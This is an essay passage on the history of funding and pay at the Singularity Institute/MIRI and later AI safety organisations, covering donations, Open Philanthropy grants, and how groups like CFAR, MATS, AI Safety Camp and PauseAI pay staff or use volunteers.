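In 2012 the Institute sold its best-known public event, the Singularity Summit, to Singularity University, a Californian company that ran courses on new technology. As part of the deal, the Institute agreed to change its name. That December, the Singularity Institute (2012) told donors that most of the money from the sale would go into a separate fund for a Friendly AI team. After twelve years spent mainly on building a movement, it had enough supporters to "Pivot to Research". Early in 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.

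A week-long workshop in 2012 gave some idea of how the Institute intended to work. Yudkowsky, Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz worked on one open problem and estimated that their results would be worth one to three papers. They were judging their own work, but a week-long workshop risked much less money than a year's salary. Barasz was also one of eight donors who together offered $115,000 to match other people's gifts that winter. Another was Edwin Evans, who had been the Institute's main donor in the spring of 2004.

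The largest gift mentioned in the replies to the appeal came from a programmer who donated $20,000 on top of $110,000 earlier in the year. He had planned to live cheaply and work as little as possible, but companies asked to buy software he was giving away, and his hobby accidentally became a business. Yudkowsky had hoped in 2000 that open-source volunteers would write the AI, but by 2012 one of them was paying for other people to work on it. His gifts that year would have covered more than three and a half of the Institute's standard salaries.

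Karnofsky had argued that a narrower purpose might help. He thought that an organisation with a broad mission, such as reducing the risks of AI by building a community, gives donors little to measure, so they need great confidence in its staff, whereas one that works on a single technical problem can promise particular results that outsiders can check. MIRI's turn to research made it easier to judge in this way.

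In October 2013, Karnofsky was still asking who did what at MIRI. According to Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky's next task was to describe a set of open problems as quickly as possible, perhaps on Facebook. Christiano was developing a result in mathematical logic from a workshop the previous November. Muehlhauser, Helm and a colleague called Malo ran the administration and organised workshops so that others could do research. The Institute had not had this support when Yudkowsky wrote his own appeals.

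### The grants from 2016

Karnofsky went on to lead Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell and is funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, followed by a three-year grant of $3.75 million in 2017 and a two-year grant of $7.7 million in 2020. The last two came to $1.25 million and $3.85 million a year. In 2011 the Institute's total budget had been about $500,000.

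These grants did not mean that Karnofsky had withdrawn his criticism. Open Philanthropy said in 2016 that it had strong reservations about MIRI's technical research and gave less than it might have otherwise. It said it made the larger grant of 2017 partly because a machine-learning researcher outside MIRI had very favourably reviewed MIRI's work on logical induction. Logical induction is a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The review was the kind of outside endorsement that Karnofsky had asked for in 2012.

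Karnofsky had also changed his mind about what divided him from MIRI's supporters. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of those he met had argued that the goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success would make MIRI the best charity, and that for some time he had considered this the main disagreement. The argument is a poor one for any particular organisation, because it would justify paying almost anyone who promised to save the world, whether or not they could.

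Muehlhauser had said in 2012 that a Friendly AI team would need at least a few million dollars a year and enough brilliant people who cared about the problem. MIRI had the money by 2020, but at the end of that year its director, Nate Soares, announced that the line of research it had expanded in 2017 had largely failed. Paying salaries had let MIRI find out whether the research would work, which it could never have learned from one person on a small stipend.

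MIRI has since changed its purpose again. Yudkowsky had set out in 2000 to pay programmers to build an AI as fast as possible, but MIRI now tries mainly to persuade governments and the public to stop the race to build a superintelligence. It employs people for communications and for research on how an international agreement might work. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. MIRI ended that year with its first public fundraiser in six years, for $6 million, and a grant matched the first $1.6 million of donations.

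### Five later organisations

Shared founders or funding show that people in the early movement and later AI safety organisations were in contact, but not that an organisation chose its pay because of anything Yudkowsky wrote in 2000. Five organisations that pay people in different ways have quite different connections with that movement.

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) teaches people to reason better. The Institute planned it, launched it in 2012 and gave it money. Yudkowsky told donors that year that he knew of no good way to find more funding or core researchers without people trained in rationality, and that his backup plans looked a lot like "Try founding CFAR again". The Institute's recruiting problem clearly shaped CFAR's purpose. CFAR employed instructors, used former participants as volunteers and charged participants about $3,900 for a typical workshop. The fees were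 new, since the Institute had never been able to charge anyone for its main work.

The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005 and which closed in 2024, paid its researchers university salaries. Bostrom had ties to the Extropians list and the Singularity Institute's advisory board, and the two organisations also exchanged people and ideas. Oxford hired Daniel Dewey, one of the Singularity Institute's research associates, and the Future of Humanity Institute publicised a paper on the dangers of AI that Muehlhauser wrote with Bostrom. These contacts influenced the research, probably in both directions. But the Future of Humanity Institute paid salaries because universities do, and nothing suggests that Bostrom needed the mailing lists to persuade him to pay researchers.

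MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that began in 2021, closely resembles the Visiting Fellows programme. It brings newcomers together for about three months, houses them and finds each of them an experienced mentor. It also pays a stipend, whereas most fellows at the Institute got only their living costs. Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at MIRI, mentored the first group, which linked the programme directly to MIRI's research. The only evidence that the pay arrangement came from the Visiting Fellows programme is the resemblance between the two. No founder is known to have said that the Visiting Fellows were the model, and many summer research programmes for students work in the same way.

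AI Safety Camp, which started in 2018, puts newcomers in small teams to work on research projects. Most now take part online in their spare time, generally without pay. The organisers also began largely as volunteers, but early in 2024 two of them, Remmelt Ellen and Linda Linsefors, warned that the next camp might not happen unless they could raise money, including for their own pay. Even a programme that relies on volunteers may eventually need to pay its organisers. The camp took its subject from the tradition that MIRI started, but there is no known evidence that its use of volunteers came from there too.

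PauseAI campaigns for governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. Joep Meindertsma founded it in the Netherlands in 2023, and it has a small paid staff and many volunteers who organise protests and write to politicians. Its fear of superintelligence owes a great deal to Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Its staffing is typical of campaign groups. Unlike a research team, a campaign group can use large numbers of volunteers who don't understand decision theory, because a large demonstration can impress politicians regardless of the protesters' technical knowledge.

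### Paid work and unpaid entry

There are far more jobs now than when the Institute struggled to pay one researcher. Stephen McAleese, in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimated that about 1,100 people were working full-time on AI safety, about 600 on technical research and 500 on subjects such as policy. He added up rough estimates for each organisation, so the total could easily be wrong by a few hundred. Many of these people work for AI companies, which can pay higher salaries than any charity could have offered in 2002.

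People who want one of these jobs may still have to work without pay first, because employers look for finished research and newcomers have none. A part-time project at AI Safety Camp lets people try the work without leaving a job, but it is harder for those with long hours or children. MATS removes much of the financial risk, though only for those it selects. Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025, has also offered grants to people who need time to study or change careers. These grants can pay a newcomer's living costs before an employer hires them.
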